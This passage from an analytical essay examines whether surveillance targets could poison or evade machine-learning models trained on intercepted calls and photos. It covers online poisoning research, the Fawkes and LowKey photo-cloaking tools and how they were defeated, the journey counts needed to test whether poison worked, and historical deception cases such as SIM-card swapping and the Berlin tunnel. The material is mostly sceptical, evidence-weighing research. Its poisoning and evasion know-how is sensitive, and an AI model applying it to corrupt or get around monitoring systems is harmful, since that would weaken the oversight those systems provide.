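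The group with two weeks of false calls would usually affect one of the 24 votes, or two if the calls ran across the end of a month. That could change the result only when the other models were almost evenly split. Nobody outside the agencies knows whether any of them uses such a system, but it would need few resources, since engineers train one small model a month and keep the old ones. In the tests, the system was right about only 54 per cent of headlines to begin with, and the guarantee covers only some of those.

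The headlines also show why engineers might prefer a short or a long window. A model trained on the latest month got 59 per cent of world news headlines right, while one trained on the latest year got only 26 per cent. For travel headlines, the longer period was better, at 62 per cent against 52, because travel writing changes more slowly than world news. By the same reasoning, a target could guess, but not know, that a model of phone habits uses recent data and a model of a language uses much older data.

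### Models that keep learning

If a model updates with every batch, a poisoner can adjust the attack along the way. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied an attacker who can alter each training example as it arrives, but doesn't know which examples will come next or what process produces them. The attacker plans a few steps ahead, alters the current example, and plans again when the next one comes. In experiments, this did nearly as much damage as the best possible attack. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard also proved a limit on how much the attacker loses by not knowing the process that produces the data.

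This is encouraging for a poisoner who can see the model, but a surveillance target can't. *PACOL* (2023), a study of poisoning in models that learn one task after another, explains that attacks on continuously updated models tailor the poison to the model's current state. *Attacks on Online Learners* (2023) adds that the attacker has to predict both the future data and how the model will change, including the effect of its own earlier poison. The Twitter users who corrupted Tay could see how it was changing from its replies, but a courier under surveillance can't see how the agency's model scores him.

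The effect of planted data also fades as the model is updated. If each daily update keeps 95 per cent of the influence of earlier data, about half of the effect remains two weeks after the last false call, and about 1 per cent after 90 days. Real neural networks forget less evenly, and *PACOL* notes that they can lose earlier knowledge partly or entirely.

Researchers disagree about whether continuous updating makes poisoning easier. A survey, *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), considers continuously updated models more resistant to traditional attacks and describes slow poisoning over many updates as a problem for future research. *PACOL* says that attacks on these models can be more damaging than attacks on fixed datasets. Both views are plausible because the survey refers to poison planted all at once, while *PACOL* describes an attacker who keeps watching and adjusting. A surveillance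 target can keep planting data but can't watch, so it gets only part of that attacker's advantage.

### People who cloaked their photographs

The best test of whether poison lasts comes from people who tried to protect themselves from facial recognition. Companies such as Clearview AI copy photographs from the internet, build systems that can identify the people in them, and offer these systems to the police. In July 2020, researchers at the University of Chicago released Fawkes, a program that slightly changes the pixels of a photograph before its owner posts it. People see the same face, but a model trained on these "cloaked" pictures is supposed to associate the person with the wrong features, and so fail to recognise them in an ordinary photograph, such as one from a security camera.

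The paper that introduced the program, *Fawkes*, claimed that the program protected users at least 95 per cent of the time "regardless of how trackers train their models". Users had downloaded it about 500,000 times by April 2021. Another group released a similar tool, LowKey, in January 2021.

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argued that no such tool could work for long, because the user has to act first. The user chooses a cloak before posting a photograph and can't change it once a company has copied the photograph. The company can then train as many models as it likes on that copy, using any method invented later, and it needs only one method that works.

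The researchers tested this on more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. In each test, they treated one celebrity as the user and cloaked all of that person's pictures that the company would copy. They repeated this with 20 different celebrities as the user. The system used a neural network to turn every face into a list of numbers, and it identified the person in a new photograph by finding the stored face with the closest list.

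An ordinary network with no defence against the tools misidentified cloaked users 55 to 77 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for everyone else.

The researchers then tested what a company could do if it knew about the tools. Because both tools were public, the company could cloak some pictures itself and train the network to treat the cloaked and original versions of a face as the same person. After this training, the system recognised cloaked users as well as anyone else. The researchers also built a detector that found 99.8 per cent of cloaked pictures, and 99.8 per cent of the pictures it flagged were cloaked. A company could use it to throw out cloaked pictures. The police could use it to find people who were trying to hide, much as the NSA looked for phones that kept changing SIM cards.

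A company that knew nothing about cloaking could simply switch to a better model.

| Tool | Released | Worked against | Failed against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fawkes 0.3 | July 2020 | The one network it was designed on | The other networks tested |
| Fawkes 1.0 | April 2021 | The network it was designed on and several older ones | MagFace (March 2021) and an adapted version of CLIP |
| LowKey | January 2021 | All the standard face networks, including MagFace | An adapted version of CLIP |

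CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI that the researchers adapted to faces, misidentified LowKey users 16 per cent of the time, about twice its normal error rate. OpenAI released CLIP in the same month as LowKey, and MagFace came out a month before Fawkes 1.0. These cloaks therefore failed against models that already existed, which makes this weaker evidence about the future than it seems.

A separate experiment with ordinary pictures covered a longer period. The researchers altered images to fool a group of models from 2015. The share of images for which the right answer was among a model's top five guesses fell from 93 per cent to zero. A model from December 2015 was right about 36 per cent of the same altered images, and one from October 2020 about 86 per cent. Some models in between did worse than older ones, so the alterations lost their effect unevenly. The experiment tested evasion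 rather than poisoning, but the cloaks use the same kind of alteration.

Switching to a better cloak later didn't help much. The new cloak normally defeated one network every time, but when half of a user's pictures had the old Fawkes cloak and half had the new one, that network misidentified the user in only 6 per cent of cases. One uncloaked picture could be enough to break the protection. A company could also train only on photographs posted before the tools came out, since a model trained on pictures of a 20-year-old can still recognise the same person at 30.

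### What the makers of Fawkes replied

The Fawkes team does not seem to have published a direct reply to this paper, but it answered a similar objection when it released the tool. Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said that it was too late for cloaking because his company already had billions of pictures, and that the company could use Fawkes to improve its own model. In UChicago News' *A new tool to protect yourself against facial recognition software*, Ben Zhao, one of the professors behind Fawkes, replied that training on cloaked pictures would corrupt the model, because they wouldn't be identified as cloaked. He also said that other people's pictures don't affect whether a user's cloak works.

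The 2021 experiments count against Zhao's first point, because a company that cloaks pictures itself knows which ones are cloaked, and that was enough to train a resistant model. He was right that other people's pictures matter little, but this doesn't help a user whose own old pictures are online.

According to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition*, the Fawkes team found signs in early 2021 that Microsoft's Azure service had trained against the tool, and released a fix. Softpedia's *What's new in Fawkes 1.0* (2023) lists a newer face network and more randomness in the cloaks. These changes could protect new pictures, but not the ones companies had already copied.

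Emily Wenger, who helped create Fawkes, made a more modest case for it to MIT Technology Review. She said companies would always find loopholes in regulation and that such tools give people "some power that they didn't have before". Radiya-Dixit and colleagues think the tools can do harm, because somebody who trusts a cloak may post pictures they would otherwise have kept private. Their test results make this the stronger argument, at least for people who want years of protection.

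### From photographs to phone calls

A surveillance target is in much the same position as a Fawkes user. It can't change a false call after making it, but the agency can keep the recording and train a better model on it later. The agency may also have stored years of honest calls from before the target thought of poisoning. One unscripted call to a relative could do the same damage as one uncloaked picture.

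The comparison is looser in other ways, and most of the differences help the target. An agency can't download a militia's plan for false calls and train a model against it, as a company could with Fawkes. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues accept that a cloak with a secret random element for each user might prevent that kind of training. Nobody had built one, though, and a company could still defeat it by waiting for a better model.

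Old data is also less useful for studying phone habits than for recognizing faces. A face changes little in ten years, but a courier may have a new phone, city and set of contacts within a year. If an agency went back to records from before the poisoning began, it might learn habits that the courier no longer has. The agency may also have deleted those records.

The biggest difference is whether the stored data contains what the target wanted to hide. A cloaked photograph still shows the user's real face, which a better network can recover. If a courier leaves his phone at home for a month, its records don't contain his journeys, so no later algorithm can find them there. The agency would need other evidence, such as a camera or an informer. Acting first is therefore a serious disadvantage for a target who uses subtle poison designed to exploit one model's weaknesses, and a smaller one for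 a target who actually changes his behavior.

A target that relies on evasion has the advantage of acting second, because it can adapt its behaviour to a model the agency has already put into use. But it must know something about that model or be able to copy an attack from a similar one.

A target may also need much less time than someone hiding from facial recognition. It makes little difference to a smuggler if the agency works out next year what he was carrying last week. The army that painted red stars on its tanks needs the Americans to miss the unmarked ones only at the start of a war. But analysts would soon see the tanks it missed and correct the model. Maven's engineers went through six versions in about eight days, so years of painting might gain the army only a week.

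## Whether a target can tell that the poison worked

Even if an agency collects a courier's false calls, labels them as he hoped and trains a model on them, he can't rely on the poison until he knows that the model has learned to overlook him. He has nowhere to send a test message, whereas a spammer can test a filter in a minute by emailing an inbox of his own, then reword the message and resend it if it lands in the spam folder.

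### Attacks that learn from the model's answers

Each message that the spammer sends himself is a query, and attackers who can query a secret model do very well against it. In *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2020) attacked image classifiers that returned only confidence scores for their answers. The attack began with a surrogate model, used each reply from the real model to make the surrogate more like it, and succeeded close to 100 per cent of the time. *Query Efficient Cross-Dataset Transferable Black-Box Attack on Action Recognition* (2022) describes an attack on video models that learns from the final answer alone, without a confidence score.

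These are evasion attacks, in which the attacker sees the result as soon as he sends an input. A poisoner has to wait until somebody retrains the model, which makes trial and error much slower. Cinà and colleagues note that most black-box poisoning has relied on surrogates instead of queries, and this delay may be one reason. Feedback is still useful to a poisoner who can get it. *FRAME* (2025), a framework for rating attacks on machine learning, lists poisoning with feedback during training, poisoning with feedback once the model is in use, and poisoning by transfer as separate threats.

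According to *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021), an attacker using a surrogate model needs only "very limited query access" to poison the real model if he knows its general task and the properties of its data, and has a reference dataset. A courier has no query access and probably no reference dataset. Even if he could test his poison on a surrogate, success there would be little evidence that it worked on the real model, as Suciu and colleagues' malware experiment showed.

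### Arrests, stops and refusals

A surveillance target can see only what people do after the model produces its scores. For example, the target might see police arrest somebody, an air strike hit a house, border guards search a car, a consulate refuse a visa, or a bank close an account.

Arrests are rare, often come late and may result from an informer's tip. Strikes are rarer still, and they may kill the people who could have worked out what gave them away. Border stops are quicker and more frequent, but guards also search cars for untaxed cigarettes or because the driver looks nervous. Most visa refusals have ordinary causes, and American officials don't have to explain a refusal on security grounds. Banks run their own models, and American law forbids a bank to tell a customer that it has reported him as suspicious.

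In most of these cases, a human analyst also reviews the model's output before anyone acts on it, and can add or drop names for reasons unrelated to the score.

A period in which nothing happens is just as hard to interpret. Masterman's *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (1972) is an insider's account of how Britain turned German spies into double agents. In the foreword, Norman Holmes Pearson, who worked with British intelligence during the war, explains that watching a known agent is often better than seizing him, because the enemy will just replace an agent who is seized. A courier whom nobody stops may have fooled the model, or he may be leading a surveillance team to his employer.

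If a visible action closely follows a model's decision, a target can use it almost like a query to the model. Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) made this argument in *Carnival Booth* about CAPS, an American system that compared airline passengers with a secret profile and flagged between 3 and 8 per cent of them. Flagged passengers soon knew it, because staff unpacked their bags or questioned them. Chakrabarti and Strauss concluded that a group could take harmless trips to learn which of its members the system didn't flag, and that random searches would therefore be safer.

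Even this signal was noisy, since CAPS also picked some passengers at random. A group that misreads a random search might abandon a plan that would have worked. Barnett, an MIT researcher who co-wrote a mathematical model of passenger screening, complains that critics of such systems overlook how probing can deter attackers in this way. Los Angeles airport went further and tried software that randomizes the times and places of vehicle checks so that observers can't find a pattern, according to USC Viterbi.

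The CAPS argument is about finding gaps in an existing model, which is evasion. A poisoner has to detect a change in the model, and that takes many more observations.

### How many journeys a test would take

Suppose border guards stop a network's couriers on 5 per cent of their journeys, and successful poisoning would cut this to 2 per cent. To tell whether it had, the network could compare journeys before and after the poisoning. A standard test has a 5 per cent chance of reporting a change when there was none, and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. The number of journeys $n$ that it needs in each period is

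$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ is 0.05 and $p_2$ is 0.02. This comes to about 585, and a slightly more exact formula gives 588, so the network needs about 590 journeys before and 590 after. It could expect around 30 stops in the first period and 12 in the second.

Ten couriers who each travel twice a month would take almost five years to make that many journeys, or half that time if the network already had good records of earlier journeys. An agency that retrained every six months would have replaced the model about five times during the second period. If the network lost a courier at every stop, it would have lost all ten couriers about three times over before the second period began.

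This assumes that the model causes every stop. Poisoning can't affect stops that have other causes, such as informers and random checks. In the table, poisoning always removes three-fifths of the stops that the model causes.

| Share of stops caused by the model | Stop rate after poisoning | Journeys needed in each period | Time for ten couriers (20 journeys a month) | Time for a state (1,000 journeys a month) |
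|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2% | 590 | 5 years | 5 weeks |
| Half | 3.5% | 2,840 | 24 years | 6 months |
| One-fifth | 4.4% | 19,500 | 160 years | 3 years |

A state that moves many people or shipments across a border could therefore finish the simplest test between two rounds of retraining. It would learn that stops had become rarer but not why, since the guards might have been short of staff or busy with holiday traffic. To rule out such causes, the state could also count stops among travellers whom the poison was not meant to help. It would then need about 1,400 journeys in each of four groups, or nearly 5,700 in total, even if the model caused every stop. The agency could increase the number of journeys needed for either test by ordering more random stops.

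The ten couriers would probably not wait five years. After two months and 40 journeys without a stop, they might well decide that the poison had worked. But such a run has a 13 per cent chance of happening at the old stop rate and a 45 per cent chance at the new one. If the couriers had originally given the poison a one in ten chance of success, the run should raise their estimate only to 28 per cent.

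People are bad at this kind of reasoning. Richards Heuer's essay in Daniel, Herbig and colleagues' *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (1980), a collection prepared for the CIA, reviews experiments showing that people trust a small amount of consistent evidence more than a larger amount of mixed evidence. Nearly 1,000 American intelligence analysts and managers took a general knowledge test and rated their confidence in each answer. The median analyst was right only 76 per cent of the time when completely certain. Weather forecasters did exceptionally well on the same test, and Heuer has no doubt that this is because they soon find out whether their forecasts were right. He also describes B. F. Skinner's pigeons, which got food at random but "learned" a sequence of pecks that seemed to produce it. A courier who credits his safe journeys to the poison may be making the same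 mistake.

### Feedback in military deception

Deceivers faced this problem long before there were models to poison. Donald Daniel and Katherine Herbig, in the opening essay of the same collection, write that a deception has three aims: to change what the opponent believes, then to change what he does, and to benefit the deceiver through those actions. They point out that people often call a deception successful when it has achieved only the first aim.

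In their account, a false signal can reach the opponent intact and have the intended effect, or it can fail in four ways. It may get garbled on the way, or the opponent may misinterpret it, dismiss it, or never receive it. A staged phone call can likewise be transcribed badly, labeled wrongly, removed by a filter for suspicious data, or made on a line that nobody taps. The courier on the call can't distinguish any of these failures from success.

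Daniel and Herbig call feedback the deceiver's "ultimate asset", because the intended effect takes place in the opponent's mind, where the deceiver can't see it. Feedback lets the deceiver change a story that isn't working or stop before it does harm. They consider codebreaking and espionage the best sources of feedback, since the opponent doesn't know he is providing it. *The Art of Deception Revisited* (2021), which draws on 18 studies of deception, likewise describes it as a form of communication that a feedback loop completes.

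British deceivers in the Second World War had unusually good feedback on whether their deceptions worked. Britain had broken the German Enigma cipher, and called the resulting intelligence ULTRA. According to *OSS Double Agent Operations* (2014), MI5 and MI6 used ULTRA to identify and catch German agents in Britain. The British then sent false reports through the agents they had turned. They monitored German wireless traffic to judge how the Germans received the reports, which Pearson called "the test of any plan of deception".

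ULTRA's value was clearest after the Normandy landings. The Allies had persuaded the Germans that a second, larger invasion would follow at Calais, and expected the story to collapse once the Germans saw the size of the first. As evidence grew that the Germans still believed it, the Allies kept up the threat from General Patton's fictional army for nearly two months. John Bevan, who directed British deception, gave ULTRA full credit for making it possible to sustain the more complicated stories.

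Deceivers can notice a failure more easily than they can confirm a success. In 1943 the Allies pretended to be about to invade France, hoping to draw the Luftwaffe into air battles that would weaken it, but the Luftwaffe stayed away. German intelligence had judged that Britain lacked the forces for an invasion, so the British invented a much larger army for the following year's deception.

Even with ULTRA, the Allies couldn't tell how much a deception had contributed to the result. R. F. Hesketh, who worked on the Calais story, compared deceivers to Aesop's fly, which sat on the axle of a chariot and took credit for the dust. Daniel and Herbig explain that a proper measurement would require knowing what the Germans would have done without the deception. A poisoner faces the same difficulty. Engineers could in principle measure the poison's effect by training the model twice, with and without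 the poisoned data, and comparing the results, but only the agency can do this.

Feedback can also be false. The Germans secretly controlled all the Allied agents in Holland who reported by radio, and for several years the Allies believed what those agents sent. An agency that found poison in its training data could likewise let a few couriers pass, so that the network would think the poison had worked and send something important by the same route.

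### Who could have such feedback today

The nearest modern equivalent to ULTRA would be access to the score the model gives a particular phone. A source inside the agency might be able to look up the score, though few employees would have access and the search would probably leave a record. The source could more safely pass on general news, such as that engineers had retrained the model or that analysts had begun to complain about it.

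With a stolen copy of the model, the target could run its own phone records through it and see the scores at once, without needing the 590 journeys. But a copy stolen before retraining can't show what the retraining changed, so the target would need a new copy after each round. Someone who only wants to evade the model can do so with a single up-to-date copy. A copy also doesn't show what analysts do with the scores.

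States are the only targets with much chance of getting either. A state that obtained a list of monitored phones, as Chinese hackers may have done in 2024, could notice when a number disappeared from it but could not tell whether a model had caused the change. A militia could query the public version of a commercial language model that an agency uses. But if the agency has trained its own copy on intercepts, querying the public version will not show whether that copy is poisoned.

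### Settling for a chance of success

A poisoner might reply that he doesn't need to know, because he can plant the data, carry on as before, and benefit if it works. Daniel and Herbig give this some support. They think a deceiver is "probably not worse off" if the opponent ignores, dismisses or misinterprets his signals. Heuer cites Barton Whaley's study of 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968, in which deception succeeded in 91 per cent of the cases where somebody tried it.

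Whaley's figure is weak evidence about poisoning. Most of the deceivers were presumably states with their own intelligence services, and the most common kind of deception reinforced what the opponent already believed. Heuer also warns that historians are more interested in successful deceptions than in other cases.

Whether the gamble makes sense depends on what the poisoner does next. Suppose the courier thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the poison worked. If he travels exactly as before, his average risk of a stop falls from 5 to 4.4 per cent, and he doesn't need to find out why. If he relies on the poison instead of his usual precautions, and this doubles his risk to 10 per cent when the poison has failed, his average risk rises to 8.4 per cent. He would have to be about 63 per cent sure that the poison worked to bring his average risk back to 5 per cent, and even then he would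 be safer keeping his precautions. Without feedback, he has no good way to become that sure.

The army that painted red stars on its tanks can risk the poison failing, because it would have sent the tanks to war without the stars anyway. If the poison failed, the army would have wasted only some paint. It would need to know whether the poison worked only if its plan of attack depended on the tanks going undetected.

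But failure can also leave the target worse off. A model that learns from mislabelled wedding talk may become better at finding couriers. In the courier's case, a one in ten chance of a backfire that raised his risk to 11 per cent would cancel out the gain from carrying on as before. Heuer points out that the discovery of a deception that protects a secret plan may be worse than no deception, because it draws attention to the plan.

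A state could also aim to make the agency doubt its own models. Daniel and Herbig describe deceptions that succeed just by making an opponent more uncertain, so that he delays or spreads his forces thinly. The poison then doesn't have to work, but the agency has to suspect it, and that suspicion is likely to make the agency start checking its training data.

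## What targets have done when they learned of collection

A target that learns of a tapped channel can stop using it, carry on as before, or put false material into it. Historical cases show how often targets have chosen each. Most of these cases predate agencies training models on intercepts, but poisoning a model would also start with somebody lying on a channel that an agency is recording.

### Jihadist groups after the Snowden disclosures

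After the leaks began in June 2013, anyone could read about the kinds of channels the NSA collected from. Obama administration officials and Republican lawmakers said the leaks had made counterterrorism harder, as Geller reported in the Daily Dot. In 2014, two companies tested this claim with public data and came to opposite conclusions.

According to an NBC report excerpted by Boing Boing (2014), the security firm Flashpoint found no correlation between the leaks and how often jihadist groups released or updated encryption software, or how often people on their forums mentioned encryption. The Daily Dot reports that the Arabic word for encryption appeared on the forums 156 times between May 2012 and May 2013, and 42 times after the leaks began. If the second period lasted about a year, mentions fell from 12 a month to three or four.

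Techdirt's *New Study Says There's No Evidence That Terrorists Changed How They Communicate* reports that the study also found that none of the groups' prominent logistical units publicly doubted the encryption they had released before the leaks. The units did warn about copies of one program, Asrar al-Mujahideen, that somebody had infected with spyware. That program dates from 2007, according to Vice, and later ones extended encryption to chat services and mobile phones. Flashpoint concluded that online jihadists had already known that agencies were trying to monitor them.

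The forum count is hard to interpret because talk about encryption would fall if nobody cared about the leaks, but also if careful people had stopped discussing security where the NSA could read it. Flashpoint also couldn't see a commander who gave up his phone and sent messages by hand. The Register (2014) quoted Flashpoint as concluding only that there was "very little open source information" linking the leaks to better encryption.

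The other company, Recorded Future, counted new encryption tools. Its *Al-Qaeda Encryption Technology Part 2* reports three major ones, from three organisations, within three to five months of the Snowden leaks. SC Media's *Al-Qaeda's new encryption tools following the Snowden leaks* dates them to September, November and December 2013, which puts the last one closer to six months after the leaks. If jihadist groups normally released one new tool a year, the probability of three in six months by luck would have been about 1 per cent. At two a year, it would have been about 8 per cent.

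The rise may therefore be real, but the leaks are not the only possible cause. According to MEMRI's *Al-Qaeda's Embrace of Encryption Technology Part II*, the organisation behind the September tool had released an encryption plugin for instant messaging in February 2013, four months before the leaks. The November tool came from the Islamic State, which was breaking away from al-Qaeda that year and had good reason to want its own software. Work on some of these tools may also have begun before June, since programs take time to write.

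Recorded Future then had another company, ReversingLabs, examine the programs, and it found that open-source code had replaced much of al-Qaeda's homemade encryption. In WNYC's *Big Data Firm Says It Can Link Snowden Data*, Recorded Future's chief executive called this "as close to proof that you can get" that the groups had improved their communications after the leaks. The finding is good evidence that they improved, but weak evidence of why. *The Security of al Qaeda Encryption Software*, by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, describes how a former NSA lawyer used the finding to argue that Snowden had harmed America, while the journalist Glenn Greenwald replied that al-Qaeda had used encryption well before Snowden. Schneier adds that people are much better off with well-tested public algorithms than with their own. The change therefore probably made the messages harder to read, whatever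 prompted it.

Agencies have better evidence than either company because they can see when communications on a monitored line stop. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) drew on hundreds of documents and dozens of briefings from the agencies. It says that some disclosures sped up an existing decline in collection, and that others led the agencies to lose sources of intelligence that had saved American lives. The committee blacked out almost all of its examples in the public version. The review also reports that the agencies had assessed the damage from only a small part of the 1.5 million documents Snowden took. The Defense Department reviewed all of them, but it was estimating the greatest possible damage rather than the actual damage.

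The Century Foundation's *House Intelligence Committee's Terrible, Horrible, Bad Snowden Report* called the committee's summary one-sided and "trifling". Barton Gellman, who wrote it, had received documents from Snowden as a journalist, so neither he nor the committee was neutral. The committee's claim that the agencies lost some collection is plausible, and its phrase "existing trends" fits Flashpoint's view that jihadists were already wary. But the public can't check how much of the loss Snowden caused.

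The two companies and the committee were all looking for avoidance. Their public findings don't describe any group that read about a monitored channel and then fed it false material. Avoidance can still weaken a model, because careful people drop out of the training data and careless ones stay in. A model retrained on that data may become worse at recognising careful people, even if nobody has supplied false material.

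### India's nuclear test in 1998

In December 1995, American satellites photographed preparations for a nuclear test at Pokhran, in the Indian desert. The American ambassador confronted the Indian government with the evidence, and India called off the test. India learned from the confrontation that the United States was watching the site, and learned some of what had revealed the preparations.

When India prepared again to test nuclear weapons in 1998, its engineers worked mostly at night. According to later Indian accounts, they returned vehicles to the same parking places before morning, hid cables under sand and vegetation, and shaped the sand they dug up to look windblown. Scientists travelled under false names and wore army uniforms at the site. India exploded three devices on 11 May, and American intelligence gave no warning. Press reports said that a satellite had photographed the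 final preparations a few hours earlier but that no analyst looked at the pictures in time. An official review led by Admiral David Jeremiah partly blamed analysts' assumption that India would not test, even though its new governing party had campaigned on acquiring nuclear weapons.

Most of this was denial, but some was deception. The parked vehicles made it look like an ordinary day at the site, and American officials complained afterwards that their Indian counterparts had assured them that India would show restraint.

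If an agency had been training an image model on photographs of Pokhran in April 1998, its engineers would probably have labelled them "no test preparations", and the model would have learned to classify a site being prepared for a test as inactive. India's concealment would have poisoned the model without anyone there thinking about models. But the tests on 11 May revealed the correct labels, so the engineers could then have relabelled every picture and gained rare examples of a well-hidden test site. This would not have mattered to India, which needed the concealment to work only once.

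India also had an easier task than someone trying to evade phone surveillance. Satellites pass over at predictable times, and an army can stop work when one is due without giving up anything else it needs.

### SIM cards in a bag

The Intercept (2014) reported that some Taliban leaders swapped SIM cards to mislead the NSA, which they knew was locating people by their phones. Its source was a former drone operator for the Joint Special Operations Command, which hunted senior militants. He said that at meetings the leaders took out their SIM cards, mixed them in a bag, and each left with a different one. He also said that some targets had as many as 16 SIM cards listed against their names, and that others, who didn't know they were being tracked, lent their phones to friends and family.

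This anonymous man is the only source for the story about the bag. Brandon Bryant, a former Air Force drone sensor operator who used his own name, told The Intercept that targets had learned to change their SIM cards and phones, but he is not reported to have described any mixing.

Suppose ten men put their SIM cards in a bag and each draws one at random. Each has a one in ten chance of getting his own card back, so on average one man does, and that average is the same for a group of any size. The agency's list of who carries which number would then be about 90 per cent wrong for these men, although every call record would still be accurate. According to The Intercept, the military could locate a phone to within 30 feet and still not know who was holding it.

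If two of the ten men are couriers and the agency has labelled their numbers "courier", each of those numbers now has a 20 per cent chance of being with a courier. If the meeting takes place on day 30 of a 90-day training window, the record for each number contains a month of a courier's journeys and, most likely, two months of somebody else's. A model trained on that record learns from two men's journeys as if they were one courier's.

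The leaders didn't need to know anything about models, labels or retraining to mix the cards. Mixing them damages any data set that identifies people by their numbers. It hardly interferes with the group's own calls, because the men are all in one room when the numbers change and can tell each other their new ones.

But they could not choose which mistakes the model would make. It might miss couriers, or it might start flagging men who travel like the cook who drew a courier's card. Because all ten cards still belong to the group, swapping would also do much less damage to a model trained to detect members of the group than to one trained to detect couriers within it. Phone networks normally record an identifier for the handset as well as the SIM card, so if the men kept their handsets, engineers could track those instead. SKYNET's designers had also listed frequent swapping as suspicious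 in itself.

A man who lends his phone to his daughter can also corrupt the data without meaning to. If the agency has labelled his number "courier", her trips to school become examples of how couriers travel, and the model becomes more likely to flag other families. Engineers who noticed the error would have trouble telling whether he had planned it. The person carrying the phone can also be in danger. The former drone operator said that strikes had killed people carrying somebody else's phone or SIM card.

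### Targets that lied on purpose

Examples of people lying on a channel they knew was monitored are easiest to find in wartime. In May 1942, American codebreakers suspected that "AF" in Japanese messages meant Midway, a Pacific island that Japan was planning to attack. They used an undersea cable to tell the base there to report falsely, by uncoded radio, that its water plant had broken down. Japanese listeners picked up the report, and the Americans soon decoded a Japanese message saying that AF was short of water.

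The Americans needed only one false message and a few people who knew about it. They could keep sending true messages by cable. Like the British who ran deceptions later in the war, they could also read enough of the enemy's traffic to tell that the enemy had received the false message.

A case from the 1980s is closer to data poisoning. Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer, gave French intelligence thousands of documents about the Soviet effort to steal Western technology, including lists of what the Soviets still wanted. France shared them with the United States. Gus Weiss, the White House official who proposed a response, later wrote that the CIA let the Soviets obtain flawed designs and parts, which ended up in their equipment. The Soviets would have built the faults into their own systems and discovered them only later, as can happen with a poisoned model. The Americans learned from Vetrov's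 documents what the collectors were looking for and which routes they used, and few surveillance targets know that much. The public account comes largely from people who took part, and others have disputed its best-known claim, that faulty software blew up a Siberian gas pipeline.

Sometimes a target learns of a channel but can't use it against the collector, because the collector knows the target has found it. In the 1980s, the NSA discovered that the KGB had bugged typewriters in the American embassy in Moscow. According to The Washington Times (2013), President Reagan asked whether the Soviets knew about the discovery and was told that they "probably" did. Reagan said this was a pity, since the Americans could otherwise have used the bugs against the KGB. A militia that wants to poison a model would have the same problem if it learned of a tap from a newspaper. The agency would probably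 have seen the report too, and might start to distrust the line.

### The Berlin tunnel

George Blake told the KGB about the plan to tap cables from the Berlin tunnel, and neither the Americans nor the British suspected that he had. According to the CIA's *On the Front Lines of the Cold War*, a full report reached Moscow in February 1954, 15 months before the first tap began working. The KGB therefore had plenty of time to prepare false material.

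By most accounts the KGB prepared no disinformation. It didn't tell Soviet military intelligence or the East German secret police about the tap, and Pachesny says in *The Soviet Rationale of Foregoing Disinformation* that even the KGB's own chief in the area did not learn of the tunnel until more than a year after Blake's report. The people using the cables kept talking. In late 1955 a small KGB team located the tap, and the following April, after heavy rain had damaged the cables, a signals crew dug it up and pretended to have found it by accident.

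The CIA's *The Berlin Tunnel Operation 1952-1956* (1968) indicates how much real traffic the KGB let through. The tap recorded an average of 121 voice circuits and 28 telegraph circuits around the clock. At the peak, 317 people in London and 350 in Washington worked on the recordings, and the work continued until September 1958, more than two years after the tunnel closed. They fully transcribed 368,000 Soviet conversations, more than 1,000 for each day of the tap. The CIA's historian, who knew about Blake, found "no evidence" that the Soviets had tried to plant deceptive material.

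Other evidence supports this. Former CIA director Richard Helms reported that after the British caught Blake in 1961, officials looked closely for signs of planted information and concluded that the material was genuine. Joseph Evans, a CIA officer who worked on the tunnel, wrote that independent sources had confirmed items from the recordings (cited in Pachesny). Sergei Kondrashev, the KGB officer who handled Blake, also denied that the KGB had used the lines for disinformation. Kondrashev might have had reasons to lie, but he would have gained little by claiming that his service had passed up such an opportunity.

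Pachesny notes that a few former CIA and KGB officers and other writers have argued that much of the material was false, but dismisses this as a hunch. The CIA accepts that nobody can be certain while the KGB's archives remain closed. A few planted conversations among 368,000 could have gone unnoticed, but a large deception campaign would probably have contradicted the other sources.

Accounts also differ on whether the KGB did anything to limit the damage. The CIA's account says the Soviets tightened their security procedures in general. The Washington Independent Review of Books' review of Steve Vogel's 2019 history, *Betrayal in Berlin*, says they made no attempt to reduce the loss of secrets.

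### Why the KGB did not lie

The KGB's main concern was protecting Blake. If analysts had noticed a planted message, they would have asked how the Soviets knew about the tap, and only a limited number of people could have told them. Pachesny adds that the KGB had just lost the use of most of the Cambridge Five, its best-known spies in Britain, and hoped that Blake would serve for many years. A state with a source inside an intelligence agency today would face the same choice between using what it learns and protecting the source. The better its information about the agency's models, the fewer people could have supplied it, and the more likely the state is to expose the source by acting on it.

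Disinformation would also have required the KGB to involve too many people, according to Kondrashev. To falsify just 1 per cent of the conversations that the CIA and the British transcribed, the Soviets would have had to stage about ten a day, and the callers would have had to keep their stories consistent with each other and with about a thousand real ones each day. An NSA history that Pachesny quotes calls it "highly unlikely" that the Soviets and East Germans had the time, money or inclination for this.

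Poisoning a model might take less consistency than deceiving a human analyst, who can notice that two calls contradict each other. A model trained on both may learn a little from each. But somebody still has to make the false calls, and any caller who knows the reason for them could reveal it. If the leader doesn't explain the reason, his callers may get bored with the script or mention real business on the same line.

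The Soviet army also needed the cables to run its forces in Germany, having begun to move almost all its military traffic onto cables from radio in 1951. A false order to move a regiment would have reached the regiment as well as the CIA. To lie safely, the army would have needed another secure channel, or a private signal to mark the messages its officers should ignore. At Midway, the undersea cable was that secure channel. A courier network that fills its phone calls with talk of weddings has to arrange its real deliveries some other way, and if that way is safe, it could use it for everything and stop phoning.

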